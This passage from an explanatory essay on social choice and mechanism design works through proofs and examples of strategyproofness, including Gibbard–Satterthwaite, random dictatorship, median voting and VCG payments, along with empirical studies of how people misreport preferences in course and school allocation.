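Row 3 is row 2 with a moved down on everyone's ballot but n's. This does not change how anyone ranks b against any other option, so b still wins. Row 4 is row 3 with a back above b on n's ballot, so the winner must be a or b. If it were b, b would also win in row 1, because nobody ranks b differently there. So a wins in row 4.

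Row 5 adds a third option, c, just above a and b on the ballots of the people after n, just above b on the ballots of the people before n, and between a and b on n's own ballot. Nobody has moved a below an option it was above before, so a still wins. In row 6, the people after n swap a and b, so the winner must again be a or b. Everyone now ranks c above b. If b won, everyone could move c to the top without moving b below an option it was above before, so b would still have to win. But unanimity requires c to win once everyone ranks it first, so a must win in row 6 too.

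In that row, everyone except n ranks a last. From there, people can switch to any set of ballots on which n ranks a first, and a won't fall below any alternative it was above. So a wins whenever n ranks it first, however the others vote.

The same argument applies to every option, so for each one there is someone who can impose it in this way. It must be the same person each time. If n could impose a and somebody else could impose b, both options would have to win whenever n ranked a first and the other person ranked b first. Person n is therefore a dictator. Without a third option, the argument would stop at row 4.

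Reny prints this proof beside an almost identical one of Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that combine people's rankings into a ranking for the whole group. Arrow's theorem also assumes at least three options, and it shows that such a rule must be dictatorial if it respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options based only on how people rank those two. Gibbard's original proof relied on Arrow's theorem, while Satterthwaite's included a direct argument. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

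### Any procedure, not only ballots

Gibbard's 1973 paper also shows that replacing ballots with another procedure would not remove the reason to scheme, even if people negotiated over several rounds or chose between actions that don't look like statements of preference.

Gibbard defined a game form as any scheme in which each person chooses a strategy and the strategies together determine the outcome. A strategy can be a complete plan for what to do in every situation, so a game form can describe a long negotiation as well as a single vote. Because the definition doesn't identify any strategy as honest, Gibbard asked whether each person always has a dominant strategy, one that serves her at least as well as any other whatever the others do, rather than whether honesty is in her interest. He showed that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives everyone a dominant strategy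 for every possible ranking of those outcomes, then one person can force any of them.

By the revelation principle, if a negotiation gave everyone a dominant strategy, a strategyproof voting rule would produce the same outcomes, and that rule would have a dictator. Gibbard applied Arrow's theorem by building a group ranking from the rule's choices. He compared two options by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which one won.

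If a procedure has three or more possible outcomes, no element of chance and no dictator, and people may rank the outcomes in any order, someone will sometimes have to guess what others will do to know which action is best for her. Replacing a questionnaire with a series of meetings may make that guess harder, but under these conditions it cannot free everyone from having to guess.

A rule could also return a full ranking of the options, which contains more information than the name of a winner and so might leave more room to reward honesty. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that no such rule can be strategyproof, under a definition suited to rankings, if it treats all voters alike and respects unanimous preferences. A computer helped to find the proof, and the shortest version found so far works through about 200 sets of ballots.

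### When people report how much they care

A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another, which is the information a welfare optimizer needs most. Suppose the optimizer has two people rate three options from 0 to 1 and chooses the option with the highest total.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's true values | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 2's true values | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
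| Total if both are honest | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Total if person 1 reports 0 for b | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If both people report honestly, b wins with a total welfare of 1.3. If person 1 instead reports 0 for b, a wins. Person 1 gains 0.4, person 2 loses 0.5, and true total welfare falls to 1.2.

Person 1 could have told a smaller lie, since any report below 0.5 for b elects a. If she had reported 0.4, she would still have ranked the three options in their true order. She only has to slightly understate how much she likes b, whereas the Borda voter had to claim that she preferred c to b, which someone who knew her might have found odd.

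Gibbard's theorem about game forms applies to rules that use people's numerical ratings, because a list of ratings is a kind of strategy. So if there are three or more possible outcomes, any such rule that is strategyproof and doesn't involve chance must have a dictator.

A rule that adds up ratings can reward lying even when there are only two options. Suppose person 1 values a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, and person 2 values them at 0.1 and 0.5. If both report honestly, b wins by 0.9 to 0.7. If person 1 reports 1 and 0 instead, a wins by 1.1 to 0.5. Majority voting would avoid this problem in a larger group, but it does so by ignoring how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

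These results all concern strategyproofness. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) shows that relaxing this to the Bayesian requirement, under which honesty need only be best on average, does not help a welfare optimizer without payments. The theorem assumes that people's values for the options vary at random between 0 and 1 and that no range of combinations is ruled out, but it allows one person's values to be correlated with another's.

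They call a rule efficient if no other rule would give someone more well-being on average without giving someone else less. They show that the efficient rules are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum of people's values, and that such a rule is Bayesian incentive-compatible only if one person has all the weight. This holds whenever there are at least two people and two options.

The proof relies on a simple form of exaggeration. If nobody has all the weight, at least one person has some weight but no more than half. That person never loses by reporting 1 for her favourite option and 0 for her least favourite, whatever she truly values them at, and on average she gains if the others are honest. Person 2 in the table, for example, values a at 0.2 but may as well report 0. If person 1 is honest, reporting 0 changes nothing, because b wins anyway. If person 1 has reported 0 for b, it reduces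 a's total from 1.2 to 1.0 and gives c a tie for first place.

According to Kikuchi and Koriyama's survey of earlier work, if there are two options and people's preferences are independent, a weighted majority vote is the best an optimizer can do when it must make honesty each person's best strategy on average. With more options, it can make some use of how strongly people hold their preferences. One 2017 result describes a Bayesian incentive-compatible rule that achieves more total welfare than any rule based on rankings alone, although it must still fall short of the full optimum.

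### Letting chance decide

In the opening example, the voter gained by lying because ties were broken alphabetically. A coin toss would not have removed the incentive, since the lie would still have turned a certain win for b into an even chance of a win for a. A rule could also use chance more broadly, by using people's ballots to set the probability of each option and then drawing the winner by lot.

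Gibbard (1977) studied rules of this kind in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Because people must now compare lotteries, he assumed that each person judges a lottery by its average value to her. A rule is then strategyproof if no one can ever get a lottery she values more by submitting a false ranking.

One such rule is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and elect the option it ranks first. A voter can't gain by lying, because her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she wants her true favourite at the top. Another is to draw two options at random and elect the one that most ballots rank higher. Gibbard called these examples unattractive. If everyone ranked a first, b second and c last, the second rule would still elect b one time in three, when the draw leaves out a.

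He proved that every strategyproof rule that uses ranked ballots and chance amounts to drawing, with fixed probabilities, from a set of simpler rules like these. In each one, either only one person's ballot has any effect, or only two fixed options can ever win.

An early step in the proof shows why the choice is so narrow. Under a strategyproof rule, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot can change the probabilities of only those two. If swapping b and c raised the probability of a, a voter who liked a best and hardly cared about the difference between b and c would swap them even if that misreported her preference. A strategyproof rule therefore cannot respond to a ballot as a whole, as the ordinary Borda count does.

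A lottery based on Borda points, by contrast, is strategyproof. Each point is a ticket, so in the opening example a wins with probability 6/15, b with 7/15 and c with 2/15. If the voter votes a, c, b, she only moves one ticket from b to c, which she likes less. This lottery is the same as drawing one voter and two options at random and electing the option that voter prefers, so it fits Gibbard's description. But c can win, even though all five voters prefer b to c.

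Suppose an option can never win if everyone prefers some other option to it. Hugo Sonnenschein pointed out to Gibbard that with three or more options this leaves only random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed probability of being the one who decides. Drawing a ballot from the hat gives everyone the same probability. In the opening example, it would elect a with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5.

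Even random dictatorship can choose a lottery when everyone would prefer another option. If persons 1 and 2 from the table are equally likely to decide, the outcome is a or c, with an expected value of 0.5 for person 1 and 0.6 for person 2. Both would rather have b for certain, which is worth 0.6 to person 1 and 0.7 to person 2. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never chooses a lottery when another would be better for everyone must let the same person decide every time.

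His theorem assumes that voters cannot declare two options equally good. If they can, a few more rules are possible, such as one that gives a dictator his favourite and lets a "prime henchman" choose when the dictator has several favourites. Gibbard did not think this was much of an improvement, because whenever nobody declares a tie, the rule must still behave like one of the mixtures he had already rejected.

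### Chance and intensity together

*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) extends the result from ballots to any procedure with a finite number of strategies. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues 2020) applies this version to a robot that learns what several people want by watching what they do.

Under the 1978 theorem, some rules can still respond to how much a person cares. Suppose a rule lets Person 1 choose between getting b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. If she values b at 0.6, she takes b. If she values it at 0.4, she takes the coin toss. Either choice reveals something true about the strength of her preferences. But this rule cannot guarantee a even when everybody likes a best.

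In 1980, Aanund Hylland proved a theorem about rules that turn people's reported values into a lottery over the options. Each person reports a value for every option, with 1 for her single favourite and 0 for the worst. Hylland showed that if there are at least three options, and the rule always elects an option when it is everyone's favourite, then the rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship. He never published the result, but *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof.

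A random dictatorship uses only people's favourites. A welfare optimizer that is strategyproof and respects unanimous favourites therefore cannot use the rest of the numbers it collects.

The proof begins with two people. Person 1's favourite is a. Person 2's is b, but she likes a almost as much. She could get a for certain by claiming it was her favourite, so an honest report must get her something nearly as good. That leaves almost no probability for any third option she likes clearly less. The rule's split of probability between a and b cannot depend on how much person 1 likes the other options, because he would always give whichever report made a most likely. Dutta and colleagues then show that the split must be the same for every pair of favourites, so each person has a fixed probability of being the dictator. They extend the result to larger groups by treating two members as one and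 adding people back one at a time. John Hegeman found an error in one step of the two-person argument, which Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) corrected in an erratum.

They also give an example of how badly random dictatorship can do. A thousand people choose among 1,001 options. Each has a different favourite, but all of them have the same second choice, which would beat any other option by 999 votes to 1 in a head-to-head vote. Random dictatorship never elects it. Suppose everyone values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and other people's favourites at 0. Electing the second choice would produce a total welfare of 990, while random dictatorship always produces 1.

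Hylland's theorem has a small exception. If people cannot perceive differences in value below some fixed size, some strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship also respect unanimous favourites. Dutta and colleagues show that as this smallest difference shrinks towards zero, such rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge. If a rule need not respect unanimous favourites, more strategyproof rules are possible, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing them fully is a long-standing open problem.

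### What the theorem leaves open

Five voters can rank three options in 7,776 combinations of ballots. For a rule like the Borda count, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that in at least one of those combinations, a voter could gain by lying. If four of the voters in the opening example had ranked a over b over c and only one had ranked b over c over a, nobody could have gained by lying. How often voters can gain by lying in practice has to be measured.

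A person who could gain by lying may not discover how. *The Geometry of Manipulation* defines a rule as manipulable if a voter who knows everyone else's ballots could sometimes gain by changing hers. Real voters seldom know that much. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people might not manipulate a rule, and quotes a reply that ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". That may reassure someone running a small club election, but it is less reassuring when the same people face the same rule every month and can learn from the results.

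The theorem also does not measure how much harm misreporting does. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" only as a technical term for strategic misreporting and argues separately for why it can be undesirable. Misreporting sometimes does no harm. Suppose person 1 in the table reports 1, 1 and 0 for the three options, person 2 reports 0, 1 and 1, and the optimizer breaks ties at random. Both have exaggerated, but b wins, as it would have if they had been honest, and neither can do better by changing only their own report.

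Lies can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose the three voters who like a best in the opening example all vote a, c, b. The other two expect this and vote c, b, a to keep a from winning. Option c then wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 2 for b, although all five voters prefer b to c.

Preventing lies may reduce total welfare more than the lies do. When person 1 lied about b, total welfare fell from 1.3 to 1.2. A random dictatorship that gave each person an equal chance of being the dictator would have removed any reason to lie, but average total welfare would have been 1.1.

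## Rules that make honesty safe, and what they cost

Every strategyproof rule in effect offers each person a menu of the outcomes she could bring about by changing her own report. Other people's reports determine what is on the menu, and reporting honestly always gets her the item she likes best.

Under a dictatorial rule, the dictator's menu contains every option that can win, and everyone else's contains only the option the dictator chooses. Better rules are hard to find when a group must share a single outcome, because that outcome has to be the best item on every member's menu.

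Honesty is easier to make safe when people receive separate things. If applicants choose schools in a fixed order, each applicant's menu is whatever the earlier ones left. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, point out that anyone can see why honesty is safe here, but that in many other strategyproof rules the menu is hard to see because the procedure is complicated. This may be one reason people often misreport even when they cannot gain by it. For deferred acceptance, a common way of assigning applicants to schools, the paper proposes telling each applicant about her menu directly. The organizers first match everyone else without her, with the schools making the offers. Her menu is every school that ranks her above the applicant it was matched with, and she receives her favourite school on it.

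A posted price also creates a menu. Suppose a mediator fixes the price of Erika's piano at $500 before asking her and Peter anything, and they trade only if both agree. Neither can move the price, so neither gains by lying. But they will not trade if the piano is worth $600 to her and $900 to him. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, the posted price produces an average gain of $125, out of a possible $167. Letting them name their own prices and trade at the midpoint is not strategyproof, and both shade their prices, but it produces a larger average gain, about $141 in the best equilibrium.

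A rule can also let each person decide some things alone, such as what to read. This makes honesty safe if people care only about their own part of the outcome. The Stanford chapter retells an example by Amartya Sen, in which two men, Prude and Lewd, have access to one copy of a controversial book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would otherwise like to read it himself. If a librarian offers the book to Prude first, an honest Prude says he doesn't want it, and Lewd takes it. Both would have preferred Prude to read it. Prude could have secured that outcome by pretending to want the book, so honesty was not safe for him.

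### The middle report

If the thermostat uses the middle of the three reports instead of the average, Ann's 18, Ben's 20 and Carla's 25 set the temperature to 20. Carla's menu, the temperatures she can get by changing her report, runs from 18 to 20, because the middle report always lies between Ann's and Ben's. She prefers 20 to anything else on that menu, and she gets it by honestly reporting 25. Reporting 37 would change nothing, and reporting less than 20 would make the room colder. Ann's menu runs from 20 to 25 and Ben's from 18 to 25, so 20 is the best temperature available to each of them too.

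Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median ideal point beats every other point in a majority vote. In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the strategyproof rules for such preferences that ask people for their ideal points and treat everyone alike. Each rule takes the median of the reports together with some numbers the designer chooses in advance, often called phantom votes.

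Once everybody exaggerates, the averaging thermostat gives the same result as one of Moulin's rules. With limits of 15 and 40 on the form, the room settled at 23.3 degrees. That is the median of the three true ideal temperatures and two phantom votes, at 23.3 and 31.7, which lie one third and two thirds of the way between the limits. A designer who announced those phantom votes and took the median could collect honest reports and reach the same temperature.

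The median does not depend on how far people are from it, so it can leave them with more total discomfort than the average would. In the three-person room, total discomfort, measured by squared distance, is 29 at the median and 26 at the honest average, a small difference compared with the rise to 74 after Carla's lie. The difference can be much larger. If 51 people want 20 degrees and 49 want 30, the median is 20 and total discomfort is 4,900, against 2,499 at the average. However, if discomfort is proportional to distance, the median minimizes the total, so using it to keep people honest adds no discomfort.

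The median also stops being safe if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose Carla likes 25 best but would rather have 18 than 20, because at 18 she can wear a coat, while at 20 she is too warm with it and too cold without it. If she reports 10, the middle report is Ann's 18 instead of the 20 she would get by being honest.

A group can extend the idea to several issues by voting on each separately. This works if what people want on one issue does not depend on what happens on another, a condition called separability. Suppose the three also vote on whether to run a fan and whether to open the window. Ann wants one or the other, preferably the fan, but hates the draught from both. Ben wants both, and Carla wants only the window. If Ann votes honestly for the fan and against the window, both pass two to one. If she votes against both, she gets the window alone, which she prefers to having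 both.

Even with separable preferences, voting issue by issue can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of the three wants to hang a picture that is worth 3 to its owner and −1 to each of the others. Each picture loses two votes to one, so none goes up, although each person would gain 1 if all three did. Nobody can do better by changing only her own vote. For AI models, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a similar rule that counts only which way each person leans on each decision.

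### Paying for influence

An optimizer that can charge people money can take account of how strongly they feel and still make honesty safe. A city is deciding whether to build a park on land it owns. The park is worth $40 to A and $30 to B, and it would cost C $50 in noise and lost parking. The city asks all three for their figures and builds the park if the reported benefits exceed the reported costs. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays an amount equal to the others' net loss from the change.

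| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported value of the park | 40 | 30 | −50 |
| Total of the other two reports | −20 | −10 | 70 |
| Decision without this person | no park | no park | park |
| Payment | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The total is $20, so the city builds. Without A's report, the city would not have built, and B and C together would have been $20 better off, so A pays $20. By the same reasoning, B pays $10. C pays nothing because her report did not change the decision.

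A can either get the park and pay $20 or go without it and pay nothing. She would pay the same $20 whether she reported 40 or 400, so exaggerating gains her nothing. C can stop the park by reporting −80, which brings the total to −10. But that would deprive A and B of a park worth $70 to them, so she would owe $70 to avoid a loss of $50.

The general rule works for any number of options. Write v_j(x) for the value that person j reports for outcome x, and x* for the outcome with the highest total. Person i then pays

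max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*).

The maximum is the highest total value the others could have reached without her, going by their reports, and her own report cannot affect it. After paying, she is left with her own value for x* plus everyone else's reported value for x*, minus that maximum. She therefore does best when the optimizer chooses the outcome with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reported values, and an honest report makes it do so.

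William Vickrey had the basic idea in 1961. In his sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which is what the object was worth to the person she displaced. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to shared goods in 1971 and 1973. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, this surprised economists, who had generally believed that Samuelson's problem made an efficient supply of shared goods impossible. The result holds only if the amount a person would pay for the park doesn't depend on how much money she has left. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply under this assumption, because everyone must prefer paying less to paying more for the same park.

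Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments have several weaknesses that a cleverer formula would not remove. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that any strategyproof rule that always picks the outcome with the highest total value must use these payments, apart from an extra amount for each person that does not depend on her own report. Holmstrom (1979) showed that this also holds for many narrower sets of preferences.

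One weakness is that the city cannot freely return the $30 it has collected. If C knows she will receive it as compensation for the $50 she loses from the park, she can report −69. The city still builds, A now pays $39 and B pays $29, and C collects $68. Splitting the money equally among the residents would also tempt her to exaggerate, though less strongly. If the city burns the money instead, the three residents together pay $30 for a park with a net value of $20, so they would have been better off without it.

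The city could give the money to people whose reports it does not use. In *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Green and Laffont (1977) studied a related plan in which the government questions only a random sample of the population. They used a version of the mechanism that pays each respondent the total of the other respondents' reports if the project goes ahead. The cost of these payments grows roughly with the square of the sample size, but a small sample may not reflect what everyone else wants. Counting every payment as waste, they found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In a simulation in which the government initially expected the average person to be indifferent, the best sample was 238 people for a population of one million and 1,300 for a population of 100 million.

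Sampling also gives each respondent a stronger reason to be careful. When everyone in a large population reports, one report almost never changes the decision, so an honest answer is still safe, but a careless one does the respondent almost no harm.

Groups can also collude. If A and B both report 100, the city would build the park even if it ignored either one's report, so neither pays anything. This only saves them $30, because the city would have built the park anyway. But if the park cost C $90, honest reports would stop it, while reports of 100 from A and B would get it built at a net loss of $20, with A and B paying nothing. Collusion is even more profitable in the version that Green and Laffont studied, where any two people can earn large payments by both reporting enormous values.

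The payments also measure welfare in money, which is misleading when some people are much poorer than others. Green and Laffont assume that an extra dollar matters equally to everyone. Suppose instead that C is poor, so that a dollar adds four units to her well-being but only one to A's or B's. If the park is built, C then loses 200 units and the others gain 70, so a welfare optimizer should reject it.

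The city can weight people's reports this way, and adjust the payments to match, without giving anyone a reason to lie about the park. But the weights depend on how much a dollar matters to each person, which is also private. If the city asks, A can claim that a dollar is worth five units to her. Her $40 then counts as 200 units, which makes the total positive, so the city builds the park. The others lose 170 units, so at her claimed rate A pays $34 and comes out $6 ahead. Tax records would help with income, but they do not show who has large medical bills or rich parents.

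### Using what people know about each other

The budget can balance if honesty only has to be best on average. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet pay each person the average effect of her report on the others, calculated from the probabilities of their possible reports. Because that amount depends only on her own report, the others can fund it without their reports changing what they pay.

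Myerson's seller, who values an object at $0 or $80, and his buyer, who values it at $20 or $100, show how this works. If the seller reports $0, a trade always follows, which gives the buyer an object worth $60 on average. If he reports $80, only a high-value buyer gets the object, which is worth $50 on average when we count the half of cases without a trade. The seller should therefore receive $10 more for reporting $0. By the same reasoning, the buyer should pay $40 more for reporting $100 than for reporting $20. These payments fit both requirements:

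| Seller reports | Buyer reports | Trade | Buyer pays seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | yes | $60 |
| $0 | $20 | yes | $20 |
| $80 | $100 | yes | $50 |
| $80 | $20 | no | $10 |

Honesty is now each side's best choice on average, every worthwhile trade takes place, and no money is left over. But a seller who values the object at $80 expects to lose $10, and a buyer who values it at $20 expects to lose $5. Both would refuse to take part if they could. Raising or lowering all four payments together only shifts the loss between them.

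The mechanism therefore needs compulsory participation. Voluntary participation can leave shared goods unfunded. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1990 result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that if everyone must agree to a project, the probability of funding it tends to zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may be why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

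The payments also depend on the assumed probabilities. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer is 90% likely to value the object at $100, instead of the assumed 50%. A seller who values it at $80 then loses $24 on average by claiming $0 and $26 by being honest, so he lies. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) finds that efficient, budget-balanced mechanisms of this kind for shared goods are not robust to changes in the assumed probabilities.

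If people's values are correlated, an optimizer can use one person's report to check another's. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out when a seller can use these checks to earn as much as if he knew how much each bidder was willing to pay.

Suppose two bidders each value an object at $100 or $200, and their values match three times in four. The seller sells to the higher bidder at her full reported value, and tosses a coin if they tie. Anyone who reports $100 must also accept a bet in which she receives $60 if the other bidder reports $100 too, and pays $180 if the other reports $200. An honest low-value bidder breaks even on the bet on average. A high-value bidder who reported $100 would expect to lose $120 on it, more than the $100 she could save on the price. Both bidders therefore report honestly, and the seller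 takes the whole gain from the sale.

If the values match only 70% of the time, an honest low-value bidder expects to lose $12 on the bet and will stay away. If they match 51% of the time and the seller knows it, even the smallest bets that deter lying make bidders win or lose more than $600, for an object worth at most $200. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists the assumptions that critics usually blame for the result. The bidders must not mind risk, and they and the seller must all know the exact probabilities.

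Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, identify another weakness. The bets separate people by what they expect others to report, so they cannot separate two people with the same expectations who value the object differently. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) shows that full extraction can also fail when the designer has only a rough idea of people's beliefs. Under some conditions, the designer can then do no better than offer everyone a single simple contract.

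### A market with invented money

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue the charity used until 2005. The charity offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of the queue, which had four to six hours to accept. A food bank's position depended on how much food it had already received relative to the number of poor people in its area, and refused loads counted as food received.

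The queue gave each food bank about the same weight of food per client, but not the food it needed. Food banks got about three-quarters of their food from other sources, and Feeding America did not know what they had in stock. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Food banks also accepted loads that others could have used better, because they did not know when the next offer would come. Altmann estimates in *Choice by Design* that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a given load under the queue as under the system that replaced it.

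Prendergast, an economist, was on the committee that designed the replacement. Each food bank now receives an invented currency called shares, in proportion to the measure of local need that Feeding America had used for the queue. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Feeding America redistributes the spent shares every night, again by need. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly for part of a load. Bids can be as low as −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

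Shares can't be spent outside the system, so a rich food bank cannot outbid a poor one by raising more money. But a food bank that overstates how much it wants potatoes has fewer shares left for cereal. Feeding America still has to measure need to set the budgets, but a food bank cannot increase its budget by claiming to want food more.

The system is not strictly strategyproof. Winners pay what they bid, so they have a reason to bid less than the load is worth to them. Prendergast argued for charging winners the second-highest bid, as Vickrey had proposed, but the committee preferred a rule that was easier to understand. Bidders can see past prices, which helps them judge how much to bid.

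The bids revealed preferences that Feeding America could not have guessed. From 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost about as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks with plenty of food from other donors bought smaller amounts of the expensive kinds and left many of their shares unspent. The food banks that mainly bought cheap food got 66% more of it than under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive kinds. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan and sat on the committee, had initially objected, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but he became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

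Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Altmann estimates a welfare gain equivalent to 32.7% more food, with 87.9% of food banks better off on average. He could not observe what food banks had in stock either, so his figures depend on a model that infers it from their bids. In that model, 36% of the gain comes from letting food banks show how much they want each load, and 48% comes from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. Better information about preferences therefore explains only part of the improvement.

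A high bid does not always indicate greater need. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that urgently wanted baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. A New York food bank won the truckload for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. The New York food bank may have needed the formula more, or it may only have had more shares to bid.

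Prendergast attributes much of the system's success to two unusual conditions. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, and the same food banks bid year after year, so shares saved today will be useful later. A city deciding once whether to build a park has neither advantage. If it gave A, B and C 100 shares each, with nothing else to spend them on, all three would bid the full 100 no matter how much they cared about the park.

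## How often people misreport, and what it costs

To measure misreporting, researchers have to know what people want as well as what they report. Some use surveys that give people no reason to lie. Others pay volunteers more for some outcomes than for others, which determines what the volunteers prefer. Still others look for reports that hardly anyone could mean sincerely.

### Course places at Harvard

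Every year about 900 second-year students at Harvard Business School compete for roughly 9,000 places in elective courses. Each student submits a ranked list of courses, and a computer picks one course for each student in each of ten rounds. It goes through the students in random order in the first round and reverses the order in each later round.

Under this draft, a student shouldn't use an early pick on a course that will still have places later. Suppose her favorite course is a small seminar that never fills up, and her second favorite is very popular. If she ranks them honestly, the popular course may be full by the second round, but if she lists it first, she has a good chance of getting both. She only needs to know which courses fill up, and the school publishes that after a trial run in May.

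In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (2010), Budish and Cantillon studied the allocation for 2005–06. Before the trial run, the school had asked students to name their five favourite courses, and 456 did. Budish and Cantillon took these answers as honest and compared them with the lists students submitted in July, when the places were at stake. By July, the most oversubscribed courses had generally moved up and many unpopular ones had moved down.

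A poll the following January, after the allocation, suggests that students had misreported strategically rather than changed their minds. Demand differed significantly from the first poll for 49% of courses in July but for 16% in January. The January poll had only 163 respondents, which makes differences harder to detect, but the link between a course's popularity and the direction of the change had also disappeared.

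Budish and Cantillon then ran the draft 10,000 times with the honest preferences and with the July lists. They also simulated the standard strategyproof alternative, random serial dictatorship, in which students go in random order and each picks all ten courses at once.

| | Draft, if everyone were honest | Draft, as students played it | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 83% | 60% | 47% |
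| Average rank of the courses a student gets (5.5 is ideal) | 7.76 | 8.35 | 8.94 |

Misreporting did harm partly by putting the wrong students in popular courses. Half the students truly favoured one of the two most popular courses, but 68% listed one of them first. About a quarter of the places in those courses therefore went to students who liked something else better. Other students moved a favourite down their list and then failed to get it. After a typical run, 84% of students could have taken part in swaps that left everyone involved better off, and these swaps covered 15% of all places. Under the strictest checks, which discard swaps that data errors might explain, the figure was still 6%.

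Budish and Cantillon showed, without assuming anything about how strongly students felt, that the misreporting hurt 45% of them and helped 5%. The students it helped tended to like courses that few others wanted. Students whose true favorite was a popular course couldn't respond by ranking it higher, because they were already listing it first.

Random serial dictatorship would have removed any reason to lie, but between 75% and 81% of students would have preferred the draft, depending on whether they cared mainly about their favourite course or about the average rank of all ten. Budish and Cantillon blame what they call callousness, meaning that a student who chooses early takes her tenth choice even if it is the favourite of someone who chooses later.

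The effect appears even when two students with unrelated tastes divide four courses, two each. If the first student takes both her courses at once, the second gets his favourite half the time. If she takes one and then lets him take two, he gets it three-quarters of the time, and she still gets hers. In a large class with unrelated tastes and one place per course, half the students would get their favourite under random serial dictatorship, compared with 95% under a ten-round draft in which everyone reports honestly.

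Schools have options besides these two rules. In the published version of the study, Budish and Cantillon (2012) designed a new draft that reduces the harm from strategic behaviour. Budish also proposed a mechanism that gives students nearly equal budgets of invented money and sets course prices so that demand roughly matches the places available. With many students, nobody can gain much by misreporting their preferences, and the mechanism did better than the first two rules on the Harvard data. Budish's *Can “Complex” Market Designs Make it from Theory to Practice* describes how the Wharton business school changed its course allocation.

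### Choosing schools in the laboratory

Many American school districts have assigned children by what economists call the Boston mechanism. In the first round, each school considers only the children who listed it first and admits them in order of priority, which may depend on things like how close they live, until it is full. The next round fills the remaining seats in the same way from second choices, and so on. Because every admission is final, a child who misses her first choice may find her second choice already full of children who listed it first.

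Parents and officials understood this. A newspaper in St. Petersburg, Florida, warned parents against aiming too high with their first choice. The office that ran the system in Minneapolis advised parents to list their true favourite first and make their other two choices "realistic".

Deferred acceptance removes the problem by keeping every admission provisional until the end. Even in a late round, a full school will replace a child it has provisionally admitted with a new applicant who has higher priority. Listing an ambitious first choice therefore doesn't reduce a child's chances at other schools. Another strategyproof rule, top trading cycles, lets children exchange places at the schools where they have priority.

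Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, tested all three rules on 432 participants at the University of Michigan. Each session had 36 participants and seven schools. The experimenters set each person's preferences by varying how much they paid for a place at each school, for example $16 for a favourite and $2 for a last choice. About 80% misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, 53% under top trading cycles and 36% under deferred acceptance.

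Under the Boston mechanism, 70.8% of participants got the school they listed first, but only 28.5% got their true favourite. School districts had been using the share of children who got their first listed choice to show that the system worked. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, that share was reportedly 75%, but it did not measure how many families had listed another school above their true favourite.

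The next table shows average payoffs in dollars. In the competitive setting, most people wanted the same two small schools, while in the random setting people's tastes were unrelated to each other.

| | Competitive, if all honest | Competitive, as played | Random, if all honest | Random, as played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 12.55 | 11.15 | 14.13 | 12.84 |
| Deferred acceptance | 12.08 | 11.71 | 13.70 | 12.79 |
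| Top trading cycles | 12.41 | 11.41 | 14.10 | 12.35 |

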